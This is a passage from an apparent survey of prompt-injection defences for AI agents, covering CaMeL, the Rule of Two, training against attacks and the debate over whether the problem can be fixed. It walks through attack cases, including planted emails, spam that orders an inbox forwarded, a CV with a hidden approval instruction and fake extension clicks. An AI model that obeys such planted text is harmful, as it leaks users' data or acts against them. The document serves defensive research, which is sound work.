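| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only the first difference is large, and on Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). The last column is better evidence, because PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, collected the most attacks and gave the strongest defence every time. A big collection therefore does no harm if it is varied.

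The explanation He and colleagues favour is that an attack tool finds one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and then rewords it thousands of times. PIPETTE discourages this by having a language model describe how each successful attack works, building a list of the known strategies, and scoring how well that list explains each new attack. The attack tool earns an extra reward

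$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi \cdot (1 - \text{ES}),$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and ES, the explainability score, runs from 0 for an entirely new strategy to 1 for a familiar one. A reworded old trick therefore earns almost nothing. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar finding from other researchers, in which training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

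Training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-8B completed 40.2% of them before training and 15.5% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, probably because it learned to give up whenever something looked suspicious. The full PIPETTE method avoided this drop, and the model completed 41.2%. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the tasks on the three models tested this way. The attacking model was small, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes, so a stronger attacker may do better.

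### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, assumes that outside text will sometimes fool a model and limits what a fooled model can affect. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm":

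1. The first model, called privileged, receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and labels them as outside text. The privileged model never receives them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a second model, called quarantined, which has no tools, and asks it for an email address.
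4. The interpreter stores the address with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the action against a policy written in code, which allows or refuses it.

If a stranger posts a message in the channel telling the assistant to forward private files, an ordinary agent gets that text in the same prompt as the user's request. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program contains no step that forwards files. The stranger can still lie about Bob's address, but the policy can block messages to any address taken from a stranger's text.

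Unfortunately the user's honest request also takes the address from the channel, so the same policy blocks it too unless the user confirms. This is the main reason CaMeL costs so much in completed tasks. Several 2026 papers measured it on AgentDojo:

| Study | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* (2026) | 0.4% | 40.4% | 87.0% |
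| *SecureClaw* (2026) | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 1.7% | 57.7% | 61.9% |
| He and colleagues, Llama-8B | 1.3% | 41.2% | 40.2% |

The small models in the last two rows failed many tasks even without the defence, so their scores had less room to fall. Policies also affect the results. *Kairos* enforced them, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that with policies switched on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks, roughly half as many as a comparable agent. CaMeL is also slow and expensive to run. According to *CapLite* (2026), it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent, though only 20 of 13,935 attacks against it succeeded.

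All of these figures come from office-style tasks. CaMeL probably suits coding less well, because it writes the plan first, and an agent fixing a bug has to read the error message before it knows what to do next. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea into a check on shell commands and found no measurable drop in successful attacks, though it didn't test the complete system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a further gap in teams of agents. In one case, a protected agent passed injected text to another, whose privileged model then read it as if it came from the user.

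Milder versions of the idea have reached products. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a system called FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels stay with the content through later steps. Microsoft has also built prototypes with GitHub Copilot CLI and MCP to defend against attacks like the one in which a public bug report made an agent publish private code. None of the major coding agents appears to use CaMeL itself.

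### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no new software. It states that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

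This was inspired by Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers damage such as deleting files. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. Removing any one property stops the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

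Meta also gives the example of a coding agent that works on a company's production systems. It keeps B and C, so Meta removes A by filtering what the agent reads according to who wrote it. An agent that fixes bugs from a public issue tracker can't filter this way, so it would have to give up B and work in a sandbox without valuable keys. An agent can also change properties during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

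The agent loses whatever feature the missing property provided, and Meta doesn't measure that loss. When a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as approval by a person. This approval is the rule's weakest part, because few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, and Meta itself warns about users who blindly confirm. The rule is most useful for deciding how to set up an agent before it starts work.

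### Which defence helps against which flaw

Defences that monitor the model's decisions don't stop a program that starts without the model, such as a hostile plugin. Some of the flaws that let these programs run are simple to fix, for example by checking which commit git delivered.

| Defence | Planted text makes the agent run a command | A project or add-on starts a program without the model | The agent sends private data out | Main cost |
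|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Sometimes | Only if the prompt names the program | Sometimes | Constant interruptions |
| Allowed-command lists | Partly, if the rules are narrow | No | Partly | Upkeep, fewer abilities |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage | Only if the program starts inside it | Only to destinations not on the list | Setup, some tasks fail |
| Automatic approval | Usually | No | Usually | Some extra computing, rare wrong blocks |
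| Narrow credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits what is there to steal | Administration |
| Model training | Usually, on the best current models | No | Usually | Can reduce task completion |
| CaMeL with policies | Yes in office tasks, unproven for coding | No | Almost always in tests | Up to half of ordinary tasks, over three times the tokens |
| Rule of Two | Limits the damage | No | Yes, if the agent really lacks one property | Lost features |
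| Checking the installed commit | No | Yes, for a swapped add-on | No | Almost none |

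## Why does the attack surface remain after each flaw is fixed?

Vendors have fixed many of the flaws that researchers reported, but researchers keep finding more. There are five common explanations. Models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Patches often block one attack route without fixing the underlying cause. Products share designs and code. New features let assistants read more and take more actions. Finally, vendors and users disagree about who is responsible for preventing which attacks, while old versions stay installed. Several explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about the next flaw.

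### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers can completely prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. By then the database has already worked out what the command does, so it treats the text as a value even if the text is a valid command.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for SQL injection. David C, one of its technical directors, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many people with web security experience assume the two problems are alike. He considers this assumption dangerous because it leads them to rely on the wrong defences. A database handles instructions and data in different ways, while a language model only predicts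 the next token from all the text so far.

In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as the recruiter's request. The recruiter's software can put markers around the CV, which helps, but the markers are also just text.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between SQL injection and prompt injection to grammar. A program can tell exactly where an SQL command ends because SQL has a formal grammar. English has no such grammar, and vendors train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

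#### Looking for the boundary inside the model

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the role labels on text, such as user or tool output, are reflected in a model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from that activity, using the same ordinary web text under every label so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

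They then tried the classifier on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It gave the passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the model relied almost entirely on how the text sounded.

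The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, 2% succeeded when the model was least confused about who was speaking, and 70% when it was most confused. This is the best direct evidence for the missing boundary. But the method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't easily repeat it on Claude or Gemini, which may separate roles better.

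#### What the proofs establish

Two papers go further and offer proofs. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, begin with a standard result from statistics. Suppose a detector has to decide whether a piece of text is trusted or untrusted by examining its representation inside the model, and both are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

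$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{TV}\right),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.98 gives an error rate of 1%, and only a distance of exactly 1 gives no errors. An average of 1% would also flatter the defence, because an attacker doesn't choose texts at random and can search for those in the overlap.

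For single words the overlap is certain, since a word like "the" starts out with the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper representations on which the model bases its decisions, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap. This is plausible, and Ye and colleagues' measurements support it, but it is the point in dispute. The security property in Pant and colleagues' main theorem also doesn't quite capture resistance to planted instructions. It requires a model's decisions to stay the same when the same content is written in a different encoding, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it.

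*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe, all at once. Roughly, the rule that protects safe prompts also forces the program to pass a prompt that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The proof doesn't cover filters that reject prompts outright, as many do.

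So the proofs rule out a perfect defence within certain designs, but they don't show how often a good one would fail. Pant and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't apply where something outside the model, such as a sandbox, decides which actions to allow.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with an older problem, the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s.

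Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. Tymshare let the compiler write files in the system folder where it was stored so that it could record usage statistics. That folder also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file to receive the notes, the compiler overwrote the bills.

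The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The compiler was acting for two parties, using authority from each, and had no way to keep the two sets of permissions separate. A coding agent that reads a public bug report is in much the same position, except that the second party is a stranger.

The solution to Hardy's problem was for each party to hand the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a kind of key that both identifies one file and grants the right to write to it. The customer never had a key to the billing file, so couldn't pass one on. David C argues that a model can't be fixed the same way because it is "inherently confusable", and that designers should instead limit what a confused model can do. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges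 should drop to that person's level.

The rule is sound, but it prevents agents from doing some useful work. An agent that had just read a comment from an anonymous user would have only that user's rights, so it couldn't run the project's tests on the developer's machine. CaMeL applies a similar idea more selectively, by tracking where each value came from, but still fails many ordinary tasks.

### Official and vendor statements

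OpenAI doesn't expect a complete solution either. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its web browser, describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully “solved”", much like scams aimed at people. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses in this agent. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used such attacks to retrain the agent, but wrote that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult.

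In August, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose rankings of software risks many companies follow, ranked prompt injection first on its new list for AI applications, for the third time running (OWASP (2026)). OWASP advises designers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten based on the number of recorded incidents alone.

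OWASP says fewer successful injections reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop them. That may be part of the reason. Other possible reasons are that a quiet injection leaves little evidence and that criminals have found stolen keys easier to use.

OpenAI's admission is more credible because a vendor has little commercial reason to exaggerate this weakness. But both the admission and the NCSC's statement are forecasts about future research.

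### Patches, shared code and new features

Fixes leave so much open partly because a vendor that can't make its model separate instructions from data instead repairs whatever the model used to cause harm. After Microsoft closed the route EchoLeak used to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the same researchers found three others. They concluded that "too little progress has been made", Infosecurity Magazine reports.

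The same thing happens without a model. Hardy considered having the compiler refuse the name of the billing file, but pointed out that other files in the folder were also sensitive. DeepSeek-Reasonix made a similar mistake in 2026, when it disabled four git features that run commands and missed one whose names nobody could list in advance.

Shared code spreads one company's mistake to other companies' products. The one-click flaw AISLE found in VS Code also affected Cursor and later Google's Antigravity, both built on VS Code.

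New features can also make old code unsafe. Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and "became wrong" when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission. To notice the danger, someone would have had to recheck every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a modern equivalent in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold Security found that the extension waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but never checks that a person made the click, so any other extension in the browser could fake one. The bug would be minor in an extension without access to private data, but here it exposed the user's email, with no warning if the user had let Claude act without asking.

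Memory, another recent feature, lets an attack continue after the conversation ends, as CoSnitch showed in Copilot. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers, more than criminals, have demonstrated such attacks so far.

### Who is responsible, and for how long?

OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to stay logged out of sites when the task doesn't need an account, read confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions instead of asking the agent to take "whatever action is needed". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison between prompt injection and scams behind this approach. It argues that people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can change its model, so the comparison makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for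 tricks.

That objection is a little unfair, since OpenAI also retrains the agent and adds safeguards around it. But the advice to read confirmations carefully relies heavily on users, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

A vendor and a user can each reasonably believe that the other is dealing with a risk. Even when they agree that something is a flaw, it may go unfixed. People who keep using Gemini CLI, for example, remain exposed to Plugin4Shell.

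### The case that the problem is manageable

Many of the flaws were ordinary bugs, and their fixes were complete. Claude Code now compares the commit that git delivered with the one the marketplace approved, and no wording can change the result. Updating one package fixed OpenCode's login flaw. A list of such flaws looks alarming partly because more people are searching for them with better tools, and each fix makes the product a little safer.

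The software industry has also got rid of whole classes of flaw before. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved space for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where the machine may run it as code. Pant and colleagues describe the response, which took about three decades. From 1998, compilers added checks that detect the spill. From 2003, processors could block code from running in areas meant for data. Newer programming languages prevent the mistake altogether. No single measure was enough, but the early ones helped long before the problem was under control.

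David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010, a decade or more after its discovery, and is now rare on websites because developers have better tools and safer defaults. He fears that AI applications are at the start of the same pattern and that the wave of breaches is still to come.

Both histories can be used to argue either side. In each case engineers found a way to separate code from data, but nobody has managed to do this inside a language model. A fix also helps only if developers use it. The safe way to pass text to a shell has been known for decades, yet OpenAI left a shell injection flaw in Codex until BeyondTrust reported it in December 2025.

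#### Better models

The best models have become much harder to fool, as Gray Swan's figures for Claude Opus 5 indicate, and this is the strongest evidence for optimism. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how attackers could once hijack a model by adding a direct instruction to a Wikipedia article. According to OpenAI, smarter models are less vulnerable to this, so attackers now use techniques from social engineering, the practice of deceiving people. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such deception better than a person does.

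Resistance to prompt injection hasn't improved steadily. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. But Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a model can apparently get better at resisting one kind of injection and worse at resisting another.

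A low attack rate can also hide a model's failure to do what the user asked. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model might handle an instruction planted in a document: carry it out, process it as part of the document, or omit it. Ordinary benchmarks count the last two as equally safe. But if a user asks for a translation of a suspicious email, a model that silently drops the suspicious sentence resists the attack while giving an incomplete translation, which may lead the user to think the email is harmless.

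#### Limits outside the model

Someone can accept that it will always be possible to fool models and still think the risk is tolerable. OpenAI compares an agent with a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company caps refunds and its systems flag suspicious messages. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard. If it is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, a separate check either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

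Narisetty and colleagues tested one such outside limit, Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. On AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the average attack success rate over three runs from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, given how badly filters did when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks. But the test used a weak model and a single handmade attack, and Narisetty and colleagues say that a stronger, automatically optimised attack remains untested.

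Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security, is more sceptical about the limits in use today. He argues that controls designed for human operators can fail when an agent is doing the work (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In some attacks, the list of approved commands helped the attacker because the agent already had permission for everything the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Engineers can fix a sandbox that an agent can rewrite, but an attack made entirely of approved commands is harder to stop because each command is supposed to work.

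Limits enforced outside the model also depend on correct information about who wrote what. Most systems treat anything the user types as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system wrongly labels it as trusted, and every later check relies on that label.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to compare by the flaws each would lead one to expect next:

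| Explanation | Flaws to expect | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No boundary inside the model | Text that reads like ordinary work and gets an agent to misuse a power it is meant to have | Attackers who know the defences fail in tens of thousands of varied attempts |
| Partial patches | A new route to the same harm in a product the vendor has just fixed | Researchers return to fixed products and find only unrelated flaws |
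| Shared designs and code | The same bug in rival products within months of publication | Researchers test the rivals and mostly find them safe |
| New features | Flaws mainly in recently added inputs and powers | New flaws turn up just as often in old features |
| Disputed responsibility and old versions | Attacks through behaviour a vendor calls intended, or through a flaw it fixed long ago | Criminals rarely use either, although both are available |

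The missing boundary explains attacks like Friendly Fire, in which the agent judged a stranger's program safe and ran it with the permissions the agent was supposed to have. It doesn't explain Plugin4Shell, ConfigPoisoning or OpenCode's login flaw, which would have worked even if the model obeyed only its user. Solving prompt injection would therefore leave a good part of the attack surface in place.

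Testing the claim about the boundary takes far more than the 129 browser scenarios in which Opus 5 resisted every attack. If the attempts are independent, 129 failed attacks in a row rule out a success rate above roughly 2.3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 failed attacks in a row, and even those would cover only the kinds of attack the researchers had thought of.

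The clearest evidence that partial patches leave products open to attack comes from Copilot and from Elad Meged's successive bypasses of Anthropic's GitHub action. But both targets attract determined researchers, and researchers don't announce it when they return to a patched product and find nothing, so published cases overrepresent patches that failed. The evidence on shared code has the same bias. AIR's attack on commit pinning worked against all four agents it named, but a bug found in only one product would have drawn less attention.

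The evidence that new features cause these flaws is mixed. Two of the three ways the ReLeak researchers found to get data out relied on Copilot's ability to save files and run code, but the third used Bing's image search, which is much older than Copilot. VS Code's flaw with links in commit messages had nothing to do with AI.

Disputed responsibility is the explanation with the least support from real attacks so far, since the known attackers mostly used stolen credentials and unsafe build workflows. Cline is a partial exception because its workflow resembled an unsafe example that Anthropic had published. The explanation would be much easier to test if vendors published how many installations still run each old version.
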